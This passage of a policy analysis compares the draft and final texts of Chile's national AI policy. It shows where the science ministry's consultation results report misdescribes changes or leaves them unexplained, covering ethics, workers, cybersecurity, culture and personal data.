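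### Where the ministry's account does not match the texts

The Ministerio de Ciencia describes several changes incorrectly in the results report. It writes that it made the principle on sustainable development part of the general objective, for reasons of organisation. The new objective does mention sustainable development, but the final policy also keeps the principle, as the second of its four. The ministry did change the principle's content. It dropped the word "economic" from the principle's title and reduced a commitment to promote AI that does not harm the environment to a mention of "social and environmental considerations".

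The draft's first infrastructure objective was already to make Chile a "global hub" for the southern hemisphere, and the results report quotes it as the statement that respondents rated. The final policy widened the hub from connectivity to technological infrastructure in general. The ministry also says that the hub took the place of a data ecosystem with open sources, but that ecosystem was a separate objective in the section on data.

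The final policy omits postdoctoral posts and academic exchanges, which the draft had included under its research objective, although the ministry says it added an emphasis on using them to attract and keep researchers. The ministry also cut a passage on investing in sectors that could create jobs, despite saying that it stressed the commitment to job creation in the section on work.

In other places the ministry credits the consultation with ideas it already had. One is a plan to publicise how Chilean companies use AI. The ministry wrote in the draft that the need for this had come up in "multiple" participation activities, which must mean the first stage, but its results report lists the plan among the changes made after the second stage. The ministry also says it accepted a suggestion to control the risks of digitalisation, although the sentence on such controls is the same in the draft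 and the final policy.

Most of these errors make the ministry look more responsive than it was, but they may come from carelessness rather than an attempt to mislead. One sign of carelessness is the ministry's statement that the general objective had previously consisted of a mission and a vision, which it merged in response to suggestions. The published draft has neither, only a single objective. Whoever wrote the results report may have been comparing the final policy with another internal version. That would slightly support the informant who told Hernández and colleagues that the consultation text differed from the one the experts had seen, though it wouldn't show whether the differences were important.

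### Changes without an explanation

The results report is silent on the reasons for the following changes, or discusses something else under the same heading.

| Subject | Draft | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| General objective | Empower the country to use and develop AI, and encourage debate on its ethical dilemmas and consequences | Put Chile at the global forefront of AI, with new capacities that contribute to sustainable development and quality of life |
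| Rights | Develop a system of governance for AI that respects fundamental rights | Build regulatory certainty that allows AI to develop while respecting fundamental rights |
| Workers | Provide protection and ways to resolve disputes over automation, without harming productivity | Provide support to workers facing automation |
| Cybersecurity | Make cybersecurity a central part of AI systems | Make AI a relevant part of cybersecurity and cyberdefence |
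| AI in the state | Reach at least the OECD average for adoption | Speed up the modernisation of the state through AI |
| Culture | An objective on culture, the arts and heritage | An action on the creative industries, under intellectual property |

The change to the general objective matters most, because the ministry's main evidence of support was agreement with the old one. In the illustrated edition of the final policy, the Ministerio de Ciencia reports 87.2% agreement and correctly says that this refers to the draft's objective. But three pages later it presents a different objective, which nobody had rated. The new objective no longer includes promoting debate on ethical dilemmas. The executive summary also adds an ambition for Chile to be the most advanced country in Latin America and the Caribbean by 2031. The consultation cannot show whether respondents who liked the old objective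 would also have liked the new one.

In the ethics section, the ministry dropped a plan to grade AI uses by how critical they were for fundamental rights. The more critical uses would have required risk assessment, before or after deployment, and continuous monitoring. This would have been the draft's most concrete safeguard, although a weak one, since the grading relied on self-regulation. The final policy also drops self-regulation and refers instead to alliances with companies on good practice. The ministry may have dropped the grading because someone objected either to the requirements or to leaving the grading to industry.

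The final policy's section on gender keeps part of the idea of sorting systems by risk. There the ministry still promises evaluations throughout a system's life to prevent gender discrimination, with criteria that depend on how critical the application is. It says that this builds on the ethics section, but that section no longer contains the relevant passage. The 2024 AI bill again sorted systems by risk.

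The final policy replaced "protection" with "support" in its objective for workers, but the actions under it changed little. The draft had two, to encourage discussion of how people work with machines and to review labour law, and neither set up any protection or way of resolving disputes. Both remain, and the second is slightly firmer because the ministry now says it will produce changes to the law rather than propose them. The ministry also removed the condition about not harming productivity. Still, "support" commits the government to less, and a trade union could have cited the word "protection" in later negotiations.

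The final policy changed the cybersecurity objective from making AI systems secure to using AI to defend other systems, though both versions also promote secure technology in general. The ministry also removed "high standards of cybersecurity" from an infrastructure objective and attributed that edit to suggestions from the consultation, although other respondents had called for controls on digital risks.

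About 83% of respondents supported the objective on culture, and the ministry's results report gives the figures without comment. The final policy still promises training, better data and critical reflection on AI in the arts, but it now treats culture mainly as an industry. The ministry dropped the draft's warning that AI could deepen social inequalities and that cultural innovation should not be left to private companies alone. The informants who said the ministry had ignored the social and cultural side of AI therefore had some grounds for complaint, though they were referring to what the working tables had said.

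Two edits concern public participation. In the draft, the ministry wrote that the policy, its actions and its future updates should draw on collective intelligence through open deliberation. The final version keeps the phrase about deliberation but no longer mentions the policy or its updates, so it is unclear what the public should deliberate on. This edit removed a commitment that people could have held later governments to. In the draft, the ministry also promised public consultations on any changes to intellectual property rules. The final version describes these consultations as "non-binding", which only spelled out what was already normal practice.

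Some unexplained changes strengthened the policy. The ministry raised algorithmic transparency from an action to an objective, and now says public bodies should give timely, clear information about the algorithms they use to make decisions, including the data used to train them. The results report mentions only Chile's "leadership" in transparency.

### What happened to personal data

In the draft's ethics section, the ministry called reform of Chile's 1999 data protection law a priority and wrote that the country had a "pending debt" on the subject, which it had to settle urgently. It also planned research on encryption and anonymisation, and trials of impact assessments, in which an organisation examines how its use of data could affect people.

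The final policy moves this action from the ethics section to the first axis, under data, and keeps its title and much of its content. In the results report, however, the ministry describes it as one of three actions "added" to the data objective. Respondents who compared only the two data sections would think they had won a new commitment, while those who looked for it in the ethics section would think it had been dropped.

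The final policy strengthened some of the draft's commitments on personal data and weakened others. The ministry now promises to push for the pending legislation and to learn from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law. When publishing sensitive data it holds, the state must protect personal data and apply standards of informed consent, while under the draft it only had to take special care and try to protect them. But the final policy drops the words "urgently" and "priority", and changes impact assessments to "technical evaluations". The draft also required research on anonymisation to avoid endangering a fundamental right, whereas under the final policy the use of data need only follow the policy's principles.

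Critics of the process thought that the treatment of personal data stayed superficial, which is fair as far as detail goes. The final policy names the European law as a direction, but the ministry does not say which European rules Chile should adopt, who would enforce them or when a bill should pass. The final policy is arguably worse than the draft on the narrower request that the ministry state how important new rules were, since the draft had called them a priority. However, a policy document could not have changed the law by itself, and the promise to push for legislation is more definite than a statement of importance.

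### Could people trace their comments?

In 2021, Derechos Digitales and Patricio Velasco complained that people could not trace a comment from its submission to its acceptance or rejection. The results report partly addresses this complaint, since the ministry describes at least one change for most objectives. For example, someone who had objected to the order of infrastructure and talent could find out that the objection had led to a change, and why.

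But the ministry gave reasons for each objective, not each comment, so a respondent cannot tell whether a phrase such as "gracias a las sugerencias" (thanks to the suggestions) refers to one person or thirty, or what they had proposed. The ministry also promised to explain only its criteria for accepting suggestions, so people whose ideas it rejected got no answer. Although the consultation was anonymous, the ministry could have published a numbered list of comments with a short reply to each. Even a complete file of answers on GitHub would show only what people asked for, not what the ministry decided. The complaint is largely justified, and the errors in the results report strengthen it, since respondents had little else to rely on.

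In its publicly available comments, Derechos Digitales said it wanted the policy to rest on human rights, and the first principle in the final text includes "unrestricted respect" for them. The group also found the action on South American alliances empty. The final version of that action names a project, a digital link between Asia and Latin America, but no longer names a responsible body. The group had also objected to Alerta Niñez as an example of AI. The final policy omits the draft's example of an early-warning system for children who might drop out of school, along with two other examples of AI in the state.

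The ministry mentions none of these changes in its results report. Because it is hard to trace how comments affected the policy, readers may miss some of the public's influence as well as the suggestions the ministry rejected.

Other requests from the group failed. Gender remained a separate topic, and most regulation stayed in the third axis, although the action on personal data law moved to the first. A new footnote says that the numbering of the axes does not necessarily imply a ranking, which may be an indirect reply. The group had also asked for responsible bodies and deadlines. The ministry put these in a separate action plan, but Piñera had requested such a plan in 2019, so the idea cannot have come from the comments.

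A close match between a comment and an edit does not prove that the comment caused the edit. Almost eight months passed between the end of the consultation and the decree, and the ministry says it combined the public's contributions with discussions among experts and ministries. It had always planned to add detail after the draft, so it would have rewritten some of the text whatever respondents said.

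These influences are hard to separate. The ministry credits the consultation with making the ethics section's account of dilemmas more specific, but the new references in that passage include a 2021 book by César Hidalgo, a member of the expert committee. Hidalgo may have suggested the additions, or the ministry's staff may have used the book to answer a respondent. The cybersecurity objective could equally reflect the wishes of the defence and interior ministries, which both sat on the interministerial committee. The final policy also corrects the estimated yearly shortage of digital professionals from 5,000 to 65,000, but the ministry credits nobody with the change.
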